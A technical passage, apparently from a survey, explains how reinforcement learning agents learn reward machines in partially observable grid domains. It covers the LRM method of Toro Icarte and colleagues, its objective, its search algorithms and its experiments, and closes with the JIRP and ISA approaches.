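Toro Icarte and colleagues chose prediction and called a machine "perfect" if the rest of the history adds nothing to its predictions. Write xₜ for the machine state at step t, so that x₀ = u₀ and xₜ = δᵤ(xₜ₋₁, L(oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)). A reward machine is perfect for a POMDP and a labelling function L if every trace that any policy could produce satisfies

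Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, xₜ, aₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward for action aₜ. The left-hand side is the best possible prediction of the next observation and reward from everything the agent has seen and done. The right-hand side predicts them from only the current observation, the machine state and the action.

The four-state cookie machine passes the test. In the cookie domain, the agent can predict everything from its current observation and action except what it will find on entering a room. To predict that, it only needs to know which of the four situations it is in.

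The three-state machine doesn't meet the definition. When the machine is in u₁ and the agent is about to enter the blue room, the agent will see a cookie with probability ½ if it hasn't looked anywhere yet, but with probability 1 if it has already found the green room empty. The right-hand side of the definition has the same value in both cases, so it can't equal both probabilities. The best policy never leads to this conflict, but the definition covers every policy, including a random one.

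The definition can therefore require more memory than the agent needs to act well. Suppose the green room had a lamp that is off at first and switches on or off each time the agent leaves. The lamp doesn't affect the cookies, so the best policy stays the same. But the agent sees the lamp whenever it enters the room, so a perfect machine would have to keep track of it and would need eight states instead of four.

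*Searching for Markovian Subproblems to Address Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019), a shorter paper from the same year, gives a second example. The agent has to reach a coffee machine behind two locked doors. Each door needs its own key, and the agent can carry only one key at a time. At the start, both keys are in one side room, both are in the other, or there is one in each. The agent can work out where both keys are by looking into either room. If it finds one key, for instance, the other must be in the room it hasn't seen. The perfect machine in the paper has seven states: one for before the agent has looked, one for each of the three arrangements, and three for the later stages of the task. It doesn't record how the agent found out where the keys were, because that doesn't affect what happens next.

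The definition of a perfect reward machine puts conditions on the machine's states and transitions, but not on the rewards it outputs. The method fills in those rewards afterwards by setting δᵣ(u, ℓ) to the average reward in the traces when label ℓ arrived in machine state u. In the four-state cookie machine, the output for {green, eaten} in u₂ is 1. An agent could ignore these outputs and learn from the environment's own rewards, but QRM needs them to work out what would have happened in other machine states.

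### When a perfect machine exists, and why it is enough

Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that a perfect reward machine exists for any POMDP in which the agent can reach only a finite number of belief states. Their proof constructs a machine with one state for each belief state and one event for each pair of an action and an observation. The belief formula from the first section computes the new belief from the old belief, the action and the observation, so the machine's transitions can follow that formula. At every step, the agent can work out its exact belief from the machine state and its latest action and observation, and no further detail of the past would improve its predictions.

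The cookie domain meets the condition, because looking into a room reveals where the cookie is and pressing the button resets the probabilities to one half each. The four-square corridor does not meet it, because the agent can keep reaching new belief states. As the agent moves east without seeing the goal, its probability of being at the east end goes from 0.45 to 0.74 to 0.85, and keeps rising towards 1 without reaching it. The construction would therefore need infinitely many machine states. A later section covers what can be proved in such cases.

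The 2019 version of the theorem guarantees a perfect machine only with respect to "some labelling function", which need not be the one a designer has supplied. The proof constructs its own events, which amount to a complete record of what the agent does and sees. If a designer's events for the cookie domain left out the button, for example, the machine could not tell when a new cookie had appeared. The proof's machine is also much larger than necessary, because a belief state includes the agent's own position. It would need separate states for each square, whereas the four-state machine does not track position because the current observation already provides it.

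The second theorem is that an optimal policy for a perfect machine is also optimal for the POMDP. This holds because, in a perfect machine, the current observation, machine state and action give the probabilities of the next observation and reward, and the next observation then determines the next machine state. Pairs of an observation and a machine state therefore behave like the states of an ordinary MDP. An agent that knew the full history or the exact belief state could not predict the consequences of its actions any better, so it could not choose better actions. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) restates both theorems and treats this one as much more important.

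This result lets the agent separate memory from learning to act. Once it has a perfect machine, it can use any ordinary reinforcement learning method on the pairs, much as the agents in OfficeWorld did. The best policy can be optimal even when the machine isn't perfect, as with the three-state cookie machine.

### Scoring a machine by what it rules out

The direct way to look for a perfect machine would be to fit a model of Pr(o′, r | o, u, a) to the traces for each candidate and keep the machine whose model predicts best. This avoids training a policy for every candidate but still requires a lot of computation, especially if the observations are images.

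Toro Icarte and colleagues replaced it with a check that needs much less computation. They predict labels instead of observations, and consider only which labels can come next, not how probable each one is. In the four-state machine, for example, the agent can't see a cookie in the green room while the machine is in u₃. A machine that keeps track of the right things should rule out many such labels.

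To score a machine, the method runs it over the recorded traces. For each machine state u and label ℓ, it collects the set N(u, ℓ) of all labels that ever came immediately after ℓ while the machine was in u. The LRM method then looks for the machine, with at most a chosen number of states, that minimises

Σ log |N(xₜ, ℓₜ)|

The sum includes every step except the last in each trace, and |N| is the number of labels in the set. A step adds log 1 = 0 if only one label could have come next, and log 5, or about 1.61, if five could have.

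The logarithm comes from a standard way of scoring predictions. Suppose we use the machine to predict each label, giving each of the n labels it allows at that point a probability of 1/n. The probability of the whole record is the product of these fractions, and minus the logarithm of that product is the sum of the log n terms. The machine with the lowest sum is therefore the one that makes the recorded labels most probable under this assumption.

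For the cookie domain, the machines differ only in what they say about the next room when the agent is in the hallway. The label often stays the same for many steps while the agent walks about, so assume that we remove such repeats from the traces, as Toro Icarte and colleagues generally did. After {hallway}, there are then five possible labels: {orange}, {green}, {green, cookie}, {blue} and {blue, cookie}. Take three exits from the hallway, one in each of three situations, and assume that the traces are long enough to include every label that can follow:

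| Situation | Labels that can come next | Cost with one state | Cost with four states |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no cookie | {orange}, {green}, {blue} | log 5 | log 3 |
| The cookie is in an unknown room | All five | log 5 | log 5 |
| The cookie is known to be in the green room | {orange}, {green, cookie}, {blue} | log 5 | log 3 |
| Total | | 3 log 5 = 4.83 | 2 log 3 + log 5 = 3.81 |

The one-state machine has a single set for the hallway, containing all five labels that have followed it, so each exit adds log 5 to the loss. The four-state machine rules out two of these labels, leaving three, when its state records where the cookie is or that there isn't one. When the cookie is in an unknown room, all five labels are still possible. The one-state machine gives the three exits together a probability of 1 in 125, and the four-state machine gives them 1 in 45.

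The four-state machine also scores better than the three-state one on the objective. After the agent has found the green room empty, the three-state machine is still in u₁, and the next exit adds a penalty of log 5. The four-state machine is in u₃, where only {orange}, {green} and {blue, cookie} can follow, so the penalty is log 3. This comparison requires only a pass over the stored traces, without training a policy.

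The number of states is limited because a machine with enough of them could have a separate state for nearly every point in the traces. Each set would then contain only the label that came next, and the value being minimized would be close to zero, but the machine would not help predict what happens in new episodes.

The 2021 experiments show the effect in the cookie domain. With traces totalling 1,000 steps, the lowest average cost was 12.6 for machines of up to five states and 6.5 for machines of up to ten. With a million steps, the costs were 26,463 and 26,462. The extra states had fitted chance patterns in the small data set, and they brought almost no benefit once there was enough data. We would expect this if four states are enough, although the search could not guarantee that it had found the best machines for the larger data sets.

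The objective ignores how often each label follows, so a label that follows once in a million steps enlarges its set as much as one that follows half the time. This makes the sets easy to compute, but it also lets a single false reading from an event detector worsen a correct machine's score. Toro Icarte and colleagues said it was unclear how their method should handle such noise.

### A gap in the third theorem

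By the third theorem, any perfect machine within the size limit minimises the objective as the number and length of the traces go to infinity. The agent must collect the traces with a policy that gives every action at least some fixed positive probability after every observation, so that everything possible eventually happens. In the limit, N(u, ℓ) contains exactly the labels that can follow ℓ in machine state u. The proof is that a perfect machine's predictions can't be improved, so its sets must be as small as possible.

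This last step is doubtful. One reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, wrote that they could not follow the end of the proof and suspected a mismatch between the definition of a perfect machine and the objective. The two do differ, because the definition lets the machine use the current observation and action to make its predictions, while the objective gives it only the current label.

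The difference matters in a small example. Suppose an agent starts on the first of four squares in a ring, can only move clockwise, and always sees which square it is on. Event A is true on the first square and event B on the third, while the second and fourth have the empty label { }. The agent can predict its next observation from the current one, so a one-state machine is perfect. But in the traces, { } is sometimes followed by {A} and sometimes by {B}, so this machine adds log 2 to the objective at every empty square. A two-state machine that records whether A or B came last always has exactly one possible next label, so it adds nothing. If the limit allows two states, the one-state machine is perfect but doesn't minimise the objective, so the theorem is not true exactly as stated. The 2021 version of the proof contains the same step.

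The theorem does hold if the perfect machine's state and the current label determine which labels can come next. A machine always reaches the same state after the same sequence of labels, so its sets must include every label that can follow that sequence. No machine can do better than one whose sets include nothing else. The four-state cookie machine is one such machine, at least on traces without repeats.

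In the ring, the mismatch does little harm. The agent sees everything, so the two-state machine is also perfect and just has one unnecessary state. The reverse error is more serious, because a machine can minimise the objective and still lack memory that the agent needs.

### The hidden force

Another reviewer asked when predicting only what is possible would be a poor substitute for full prediction. The published paper gives an example called the gravity domain. The agent gets a reward for eating a cookie, but an invisible force pulls it down, so when it tries to move up, it usually moves down instead. Pressing a button turns the force off, and pressing it again turns the force back on. The best plan is to press the button once and then go to the cookie.

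The agent can't see whether the force is on, so it has to keep track. With the events "pressed" and "eaten", a perfect machine can have just two states, one for when the force is on and one for when it is off, and each button press switches between them. A one-state machine isn't perfect because the same attempt to move up, from the same observation, has very different results depending on whether the force is on.

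But the LRM objective gives the same score to the perfect machine and one that ignores the button. With the force on, an upward move still succeeds occasionally, so the agent can still reach the cookie. Every label that can follow when the force is off can therefore also follow when it is on. Dividing the steps between two machine states makes none of the sets of possible next labels smaller, even with more data.

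The objective discards two kinds of evidence that could have revealed the force. One is the raw observations, which show that upward moves usually fail until the agent presses the button. The other is how often each label occurs. A randomly moving agent can eat the cookie whether the force is on or off, but it would do so more often with the force off.

A different list of events might also help. Since events can depend on the agent's action, a designer could add one for moving down after trying to move up. If this never happened with the force off, the two-state machine could rule that label out in one of its states, which would lower its objective value. But a designer who thought to add this event would probably already suspect the force.

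QRM's shared updates can be biased when part of the environment is hidden, so the hidden force would cause problems even if the agent had the perfect machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues partly addressed this by updating a machine state only if the new label belongs to its set N(u, ℓ). In the cookie domain, this stops the agent from using the sight of a cookie in the green room to update u₀, where there is no cookie. In the gravity domain, the sets are the same for both machine states, so every experience passes the check. The agent's failed attempts to move up while the force is on would then lower its estimate of the value of moving up when the force is off.

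## 2019 to 2023: searching for the machine while learning to act

Scoring one reward machine by the labels it rules out takes little computation, but there are far too many machines to score them all. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore needed a search method, and the agent needed a way to recover if the search returned a poor machine. They used one search method in the 2019 paper and compared four in the extended version, which they released in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023.

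### Preparing the traces

The search works only on labels, so its first step is to run the labelling function over each recorded trace. The result is very repetitive, because an agent that wanders at random can spend many steps in one room. Take this short trace from the cookie domain:

{hallway}, {hallway}, {hallway}, {orange}, {orange}, {orange, pressed}, {orange}, {hallway}, {hallway}, {blue}

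Toro Icarte and colleagues compressed such traces by keeping one label from each run of identical ones:

{hallway}, {orange}, {orange, pressed}, {orange}, {hallway}, {blue}

In the cookie domain, compression reduced a million steps to about 49,000 labels on average. This saves a lot of time because the search has to run every candidate machine over the traces.

Compression assumes that seeing the same label again tells the agent nothing new about the hidden state. This holds in the cookie domain, where it doesn't matter whether the agent spent four steps in the hallway or eight, but it would fail if the cookie vanished after ten steps. Compression might then still help the search find a good machine quickly, but the best machine for the compressed traces might not be the best for the originals.

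Labels do repeat when the agent later uses the machine, and this can cause trouble. Suppose a machine moves from u₀ to u₁ on {hallway}, and from u₁ to u₂ on another {hallway}. The second move would cost nothing in the search, where the label never comes twice in a row, but an agent standing in the hallway would drift from one machine state to the next. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore added a rule:

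if δᵤ(u′, ℓ) = u, then δᵤ(u, ℓ) = u

In words, a label that brings the machine into a state must also keep it there.

The machine begins in u₀ and reads only the labels after the first. In the original traces, the second label is usually another {hallway}, but in the compressed trace above it is {orange}, so the machine would miss a {hallway} that it normally reads. They therefore kept the first label separate and compressed only the rest, which leaves {hallway} at the start twice.

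The rule against drifting excludes some useful machines. In the gravity domain from the previous section, the perfect machine has two states, and {pressed} switches between them. The rule forbids this because {pressed} leads both into and out of each state. So with compressed traces, the search couldn't return this machine even if the objective were changed to favour it.

The next step combines the traces into a prefix tree, which stores each shared beginning only once. For the traces (b), (a, b) and (a, c), the tree has five nodes, which represent the empty trace, a, b, ab and ac. A reward machine always reaches the same state after the same sequence of labels, so a solver can assign one machine state to each node instead of one to every step of every trace. The tree also records how many traces pass through each node, and the solver multiplies the node's loss by that number.

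The saving depends on the domain. A million steps in the cookie domain make up only 200 episodes of 5,000 steps, and random episodes soon diverge. Shorter episodes are likely to overlap more.

### Four ways to search

Two of the four methods are exact, meaning that given enough time, they find the best machine and prove that it is the best. One of them, mixed integer linear programming, describes the problem with linear constraints and variables that here are mostly 0 or 1. Some variables record the machine state at each node of the tree, and others record the machine's transitions and the labels that can follow. The logarithm in the LRM objective isn't linear, so there is also a 0-or-1 variable for every possible size of each set N(u, ℓ), and the logarithms of those sizes are constants. With a million steps from the cookie domain and up to ten machine states, there can be almost half a million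 variables for the nodes alone.

Constraint programming accepts a wider range of conditions and needs far fewer variables. The only unknowns are the transitions, of which there are 90 with nine labels and ten machine states, and the solver computes the rest of the objective from them.

Exact solvers build a solution one choice at a time and discard partial solutions that can't lead to the best one. However, the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of variables.

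Local search does not prove that the machine it returns is the best possible. It starts with a random machine and scores all its neighbours, the machines that differ from it in exactly one transition. It moves to the best neighbour and repeats this until no neighbour is better, then starts again from another random machine. When time runs out, it returns the best machine it has seen. A machine with ten states and nine labels has 90 transitions, each of which could lead to nine other states, so each round scores 810 machines.

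Tabu search checks the same neighbours but always moves to the best one that is not on a list of recently visited machines. It does this even if the score gets worse, which can help it get past a machine that has no better neighbour. The 2019 paper used this method. Toro Icarte and colleagues had also tried integer programming and evolutionary algorithms, among others, and found local search methods such as tabu search the most effective when time was short.

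For the later comparison, they recorded random behaviour in three domains: the cookie domain and two others described below. They made five data sets of each of four sizes per domain, and ran each method on every data set with a limit of five states and again with a limit of ten. This gave 120 problems, each with a limit of ten minutes on 62 processor cores. The exact methods used sophisticated commercial solvers, and the other two used simple Python code. The table shows the number of problems, out of 30 for each data set size, on which each method found the best machine. Ties count for every method involved.

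| Steps of experience | Integer programming | Constraint programming | Local search with restarts | Tabu search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 29 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 21 | 18 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 6 | 27 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 4 | 30 | 8 |
| All 120 problems | 38 | 60 | 85 | 28 |

The exact methods scored best on the smallest data sets, but good scores mean least there because machines can fit chance patterns in so little data. On the largest data sets, local search found the best machine every time. Tabu search was rarely far behind. Averaged over all the problems, its score was 1 per cent worse than that of local search, compared with 9 per cent for constraint programming and 34 per cent for integer programming.

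Some of the scores show that a solver ran out of time. Raising the limit from five states to ten can't make the best possible score worse, because a ten-state machine can copy any five-state one. But with the higher limit, the average score for integer programming worsened from 3,097 to 3,197 on 100,000 steps from the cookie domain, and the score for tabu search worsened from 26,833 to 27,092 on a million steps.

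### Learning the machine and the policy together

The agent doesn't collect all its data before it starts learning to act. The full method, with the settings from the experiments, works as follows:

1. The agent acts at random for 200,000 steps and records its traces.
2. The search finds a first machine with at most ten states, along with its sets N(u, ℓ) of labels that can come next.
3. The agent learns a policy based on its observation and the machine state. It takes a random action 10 per cent of the time, and each new label updates the machine state.
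4. If a new label is not in N(u, ℓ), the machine had wrongly ruled it out. The agent adds the current trace to its data and searches again.
5. If the new machine has a lower cost than the old one, the agent adopts it, ends the episode and learns a new policy from scratch. Otherwise, it keeps the old machine and its policy.

The fourth step matters because an agent that acts randomly may not reach the later stages of a task. If it has to open two locked doors, for instance, it may not get through both during the first 200,000 steps. As its policy improves, the agent reaches situations that the first machine could not account for. But when it adopts a new machine, it loses everything it has learned about how to act. Toro Icarte and colleagues did not know how best to carry over an old policy to a new machine.

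The check in the fourth step catches only machines that rule out too much, so it would miss the naive machine for the cookie domain, which rules out too little. Once that machine's set for the hallway contains all five labels that can follow, nothing the agent finds in a room will trigger a new search. If the first search returned this machine, the agent would probably keep it permanently.

Tabu search seems to have worked well in practice. In the 2019 experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues compared the machines it found with perfect machines they had written by hand, and most of the learned machines scored at least as well on the same data. A learned machine can score better than the perfect one when the data are incomplete, because it rules out labels that can occur but have not occurred yet. The agent can correct this error because such a label triggers a new search when it appears.

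### Sharing experience when the state is hidden

Any standard method can learn the policy in the third step. Toro Icarte and colleagues used a double deep Q-network (DDQN) and DQRM. DDQN is a variant of the deep Q-network that uses one network to choose the next action and an older copy to estimate that action's value. They gave it the machine state as part of its input. DQRM is a version of QRM with a separate neural network for each machine state.

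DDQN learns from each step only in the machine state where the step happened. QRM also uses the step to update the values of the other machine states, which biases those values if the step was less likely in those states. The cookie domain gives an idea of how large this bias can be.

Suppose an agent with the four-state machine has entered the green room from the hallway 400 times, 100 times in each machine state. It found a cookie on all 100 visits in u₂, when it knew the cookie was there, and on 50 of the 100 in u₁, when the cookie could have been in either room. It found none in u₀ or u₃. If QRM shares every experience, all four machine states learn from the same 400 visits, 150 of which led to a cookie.

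The check from the previous section, which accepts an experience only if the new label is in N(u, ℓ), has the following effect here:

| Machine state | True chance of a cookie in the green room | Share of cookies in the shared experience | Share after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no cookie | 0% | 37.5% | 0% |
| u₁: cookie in either room | 50% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| u₂: cookie in the green room | 100% | 37.5% | 100% |
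| u₃: cookie in the blue room | 0% | 37.5% | 0% |

The check corrects three of the four machine states. In u₁, the agent may find the green room either empty or with a cookie, so the check accepts every visit, and the share for u₁ depends on how the agent has behaved. If the agent usually tries the blue room first, most of its visits to the green room come after finding the blue one empty, and the share will be close to 100 per cent. This probably does little harm in the cookie domain, where the agent has to try one of the rooms first anyway. It is more serious in the gravity domain, as the previous section explained.

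### The experiments on three domains

The other two test domains had the same layout as the cookie domain, and again the agent saw only the room it was in. In all three domains, the right way to go from the hallway depended on what the agent had seen before.

In the symbol domain, the blue and green rooms each contain a club, a spade and a diamond. A sign in the orange room shows one of these symbols, sometimes with an arrow. A club with an arrow pointing right, for example, means the agent should go to the club in the room on the right. If there is no arrow, it can go to the club in either room. The episode ends when the agent reaches any symbol, and it receives a reward of +1 for a correct one or −1 for a wrong one.

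The third was the 2-keys domain, the task with two locked doors from the previous section. The agent gets a reward of +1 at the coffee machine and must pass through the hallway at least four times on the way.

The domains need different amounts of memory. Four machine states are enough for the cookie domain, and the perfect machine for 2-keys has seven. The symbol domain has nine possible instructions (three symbols, each with a left arrow, a right arrow or none), so a machine that records which one was given needs ten states, one for each instruction and one for before the agent has read the sign. The results of local search on a million steps are consistent with this. Raising the limit from five states to ten lowered the cost by 9 per cent in the symbol domain and 4 per cent in 2-keys, but made almost no difference in the cookie domain.

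Toro Icarte and colleagues compared their agents with four others from 2015 to 2017. One was DDQN without a reward machine, which received its last ten observations instead. The other three, A3C, ACER and PPO, adjust a policy directly and used a recurrent network called an LSTM (long short-term memory) to summarise the past. The graphs of the results do not treat all the agents alike:

| Agent | Memory | Runs per domain | Reward shown |
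|---|---|---|---|
| LRM with DDQN or DQRM | Learned reward machine | 30 | Median |
| DDQN | Last ten observations | 5 | Maximum |
| A3C, ACER, PPO | LSTM | 30 for each method | Maximum |

A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019) called this difference "unnecessary and a bit odd", but it favours the baselines. For each period of 10,000 steps, the graphs show the highest reward from any of a baseline's runs, so a single line can combine the best periods of several runs. This had some justification for the LSTM agents, because each run used a randomly chosen network size and learning rate, and some of those choices were bound to be poor.

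The baselines also received the labels. Every agent got a set of grids showing its position, the squares it could see and the objects on them, together with the events that were currently true. The LRM agents therefore had no better information about the current state, and their advantage had to come from how they used earlier information.

The LRM agents did far better than the baselines in all three domains. With machines found by local search, they learned an optimal policy in the cookie domain and one close to optimal in the symbol domain. The baselines did better than random behaviour but made little progress in any of the domains.

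DQRM generally learned faster than DDQN with a learned machine, and in 2-keys it ended with considerably better policies. But it was less stable when the machines came from tabu search. Toro Icarte and colleagues suspected that this search found worse machines, which would hurt DQRM more because it relies more on the machine.

In a separate test, both methods used the same handwritten perfect machine for 2-keys, so they differed only in how they learned the policy. After a million training steps, the DQRM agent completed the task in 83 steps and the DDQN agent in 102. During training, the DDQN agent spent much of its time trying to open the second door without a key. The DQRM agent had a separate network for the last stage of the task, which only had to learn to take the key to the door and get the coffee. Each method was run only once, so the result illustrates the difference but isn't a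 reliable measure of it.

### What the baselines leave open

One NeurIPS reviewer expected DDQN to solve the tasks given a long enough history, and asked whether ten observations were enough. In the journal version, Toro Icarte and colleagues replied that the best path between any two rooms takes fewer than ten steps, so a ten-observation window contains all the agent needs. This holds for an agent that goes straight from one room to the next, but failed moves and random exploration can push the last room out of the window. The argument is weaker for 2-keys, where the agent must remember where the second key is while it takes the first one to a door and comes back.

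The researchers also call the three problems "unsolvable" by A3C, ACER and PPO, but the experiments show only that these methods failed to solve them within a few million steps with the tested settings.

They don't show that an LSTM is a worse memory than a reward machine, either, because the two received different training. The LSTM agents had only rare rewards from which to learn what to remember. LRM chose its machine by how well it predicted labels, so it could learn from every change of label, even without a reward. A fairer test of the memory would also train the LSTM to predict what comes next. Another reviewer said that LRM resembles methods that learn a model of their environment, and that the comparison should include one. The journal version has the same four baselines and three domains.

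The choice of events also helped LRM. In 2-keys, the events included "exactly one key in this room" and "two keys in this room", which is what the agent needs to remember to work out where the keys are. The baselines received the same events among many other inputs, while LRM's memory could depend only on the events. The result therefore applies to small grids where someone has already identified the facts worth remembering.

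### Would the search scale?

The reviewer who asked about DDQN's history was mainly worried about whether the search would scale to larger problems, and asked how long it took and how often the agent repeated it. The journal version reports that a local search of up to 100 steps, using 62 parallel workers, learned a machine from a million transitions in under 2.5 minutes in each domain. The 2019 paper had given the same figure for tabu search. That running time is equivalent to up to two and a half hours on a single processor core. The agent may have to search many times, but neither version reports how often it did.

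Scoring neighbours takes most of the time. With ten machine states, each additional label adds 90 neighbours, and n events can form up to 2ⁿ labels, although only those that occur in the traces matter. The timing is reassuring for domains like these, where few labels occur, but it is weak evidence of how long the search would take in an environment with dozens of independent events. Toro Icarte and colleagues accept that scoring every neighbour may become impractical, and suggest using techniques from research on very large neighbourhood search.

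### Later tests

Other researchers have since used the cookie domain, mainly to test ways of learning automata. In *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020), the agent had a separate action for eating the cookie, which left crumbs, and it learned the perfect machine every time. *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (2024) compared three algorithms on a version with a horizon of nine steps. All three learned automata that allowed an optimal policy, the fastest in 0.08 seconds and the slowest in about 6. These automata had 91 to 220 states, while the perfect reward machine has four, partly because two of the algorithms use separate states for each time step. The comparison did not include a recurrent network.

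Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025) left LRM out of their comparison of learning methods in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, arguing that the running time and quality of a local search depend only on how the user tunes it. Tuning matters, but one can still give several methods the same time and compare the machines they find, as Toro Icarte and colleagues did with their 120 problems.

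Recurrent agents have since improved. Wang and colleagues found that even networks with frozen random weights could support recall over hundreds of steps, far longer than it takes to cross the hallway. They tested on a delayed-recall task called MemoryChain and a collection of partially observable environments called POPGym, not on the cookie, symbol or 2-keys domains. Later work on noisy labels does use recurrent PPO as a baseline (see below). However, no one seems to have published a test of the strongest current memory agents on the three original domains. Such agents could probably remember what was in a room while crossing a hallway, but it is less clear whether they would learn to do so from such rare rewards.

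## 2019 to 2022: learning the smallest machine that explains the reward

While Toro Icarte and colleagues worked on hidden states, other groups had agents learn reward machines in environments like OfficeWorld, where only the reward depends on the past. Their agents looked for the smallest machine that agreed with all the rewards received so far. This criterion would produce only the naive machine in the cookie domain, but in OfficeWorld a machine that is too small eventually outputs a wrong reward.

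### One counterexample at a time

Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method called JIRP, which alternates between learning to act and correcting the machine:

1. The agent runs an episode of QRM with its current machine.
2. It feeds the episode's labels to the machine and compares the outputs with the rewards it actually received.
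3. If they differ anywhere, the episode is a counterexample. The agent stores it and looks for the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards in all the stored counterexamples.
4. It starts learning its values again with the new machine.

Here is how this could go in the coffee task, leaving out decorations and whatever follows the first wrong output in each episode:

| Current machine | Labels of the next counterexample | Last output | Actual reward |
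|---|---|---|---|
| One state, always outputs 0 | {coffee}, { }, { }, {office} | 0 | 1 |
| One state, outputs 1 for {office} | { }, {office} | 1 | 0 |
| Two states, switches at every { } | { }, { }, { }, { }, {office} | 1 | 0 |
| Two states, moves from u₀ to u₁ on {coffee} | None | – | – |

After the first counterexample, a one-state machine that rewards every visit to the office still fits the only stored episode. When the agent then goes to the office without coffee and gets no reward, the machine needs more than one state, because a single state would have to output both 1 and 0 for {office}.

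With two states, the search could find the right machine immediately, but it could also find the one in the third row. That machine ignores coffee and rewards a visit to the office after an even number of empty labels, which happens to fit both stored episodes. It fails once the agent wastes a step by walking into a wall on its way to the office. To fit all three episodes, a two-state machine must move from u₀ to u₁ on {coffee} and stay in its current state on empty labels.

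JIRP finds the smallest machine with a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. For a given k, the formula describes a machine with k states that reproduces every stored episode. Its variables stand for statements such as "{coffee} takes the machine from u₀ to u₁". The solver tries k = 1, then k = 2, and so on, and the first formula it can satisfy gives the machine. Deciding whether a machine of a given size exists is NP-complete, and Xu and colleagues say the approach doesn't scale to large problems.

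### What the guarantee assumes

Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP converges to an optimal policy with probability 1. The main steps are:

- The true machine fits every episode, so the smallest machine that fits the stored ones is never larger than the true one.
- Each new machine fits all the earlier counterexamples, so the agent never returns to a machine it has rejected.
- There are only finitely many machines to try, so the agent eventually stops changing its machine.
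- If the last machine were still wrong about some sequence of labels that can occur, the agent would eventually meet such a sequence and have to change the machine again.

The last step requires the agent to explore by taking random actions with some fixed probability, so that every possible episode eventually happens. Episodes must also be long enough to reveal any error. The theorem requires at least 2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1 steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of states in the true machine. For a grid of 108 squares and a machine with three states, this worst-case figure is about 2.6 × 10³³ steps. In the office, a few dozen steps are enough to expose most errors. But the theorem doesn't cover the 1,000-step episodes that Xu and colleagues used there, and it doesn't give the number of episodes the agent needs.

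Their experiments also depart from the theorem by replacing the SAT solver with RPNI, a faster state-merging method. RPNI starts from a prefix tree of the stored episodes, with one machine state for each node, and tries to merge pairs of states. It keeps a merge only if the resulting machine still reproduces all the rewards. The running time grows only polynomially with the amount of data, but RPNI may not find the smallest machine, and the convergence guarantee no longer applies.

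### How well it worked

JIRP still found optimal policies in all three test environments, over ten runs in each. One was a road map on which a car had to reach a destination while obeying right-of-way rules. It had to stop for exactly one time step at each intersection on ordinary roads, and was not allowed to stop on priority roads. JIRP learned this task within 100,000 steps. In a typical run, the learned machine differed from the handwritten one but gave the same rewards for every sequence of labels that could occur.

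JIRP took up to 150,000 steps in OfficeWorld and 400,000 in a Minecraft-like grid, with four tasks in each. The researchers compared it with a hierarchical method and with Q-learning that had one bit of memory per event to record whether it had happened yet. Both baselines earned almost no reward on the road map, even after two million steps. They reached about 60 per cent of the best average reward in OfficeWorld and 50 per cent in the Minecraft-like grid.

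Part of this gap must come from the baseline's memory. After the car's first stop, the bit for stopping stays on, so it can't show whether the car has already waited at the current intersection. Two of the four tasks in each grid world also require the agent to do something twice, such as collecting coffee for the office and then again for the front desk, which a bit can't record either. A baseline with the correct machine would have shown how much JIRP lost by having to learn it.

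### Learning from success, failure and unfinished episodes

*Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2019) contains that comparison. Its method, ISA, is for tasks with a single goal. It sorts traces into three types: goal traces, which end in success; dead-end traces, which end in failure, for example because the agent broke a decoration; and incomplete traces, in which the task is still going on.

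ISA learns a subgoal automaton, which is a reward machine with one accepting state and one rejecting state. Every goal trace must end in the accepting state, every dead-end trace in the rejecting state, and every incomplete trace in neither. The automaton for the coffee task has four states: u₀, u₁ (the agent has coffee), the accepting state, and the rejecting state.

The transitions carry logical formulas instead of complete labels. For example, the automaton moves from u₀ to u₁ on "coffee and not office", whatever other events are true. ISA learns these formulas with inductive logic programming, which searches for a small set of logical rules that accounts for a set of examples. The rules state when a transition does not happen. The move from u₀ to u₁ needs only two rules, one that blocks it if there is no coffee and one that blocks it if the agent is at the office. ISA therefore doesn't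 need a preset limit on the length of a formula, though it does limit the number of separate transitions between two states.

ISA learns its first automaton after the agent has reached the goal once. It then learns a new one whenever a trace ends in the wrong type of state or satisfies the formulas of two conflicting transitions. It tries small automata first and adds a state only when no automaton of the current size fits.

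Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested ISA on 100 random versions of OfficeWorld, with 20,000 episodes of up to 100 steps on each. The learner itself needed very few traces. These are averages over ten runs, with the number of states in the smallest automaton for each task:

| Task | States | Goal traces | Dead-end traces | Incomplete traces | Total | Time spent learning automata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
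| Deliver coffee | 4 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 0.5 s |
| Deliver coffee and mail | 6 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 19.1 | 34.5 | 43.3 s |
| Visit A, B, C and D in order | 6 | 1.7 | 11.6 | 19.2 | 32.5 | 63.0 s |

The agents learned about as well as agents that had the correct automaton from the start, mainly because most corrections came in the first few episodes. When the researchers removed the events that the coffee-and-mail task didn't need, the learner used 46 per cent fewer traces and 92 per cent less time.

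The search can also waste time on duplicates, since swapping the names of two intermediate states doesn't change what an automaton does. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues therefore required traces to visit the states in increasing order, which fixes the names in the A-to-D task. In the coffee-and-mail task, this still left two copies of the correct automaton, because no trace visits both the state for having only coffee and the state for having only mail. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020), the longer version of the paper, numbers the states in a fixed order so that the search considers only one copy. It also reports good results in an environment with continuous states.

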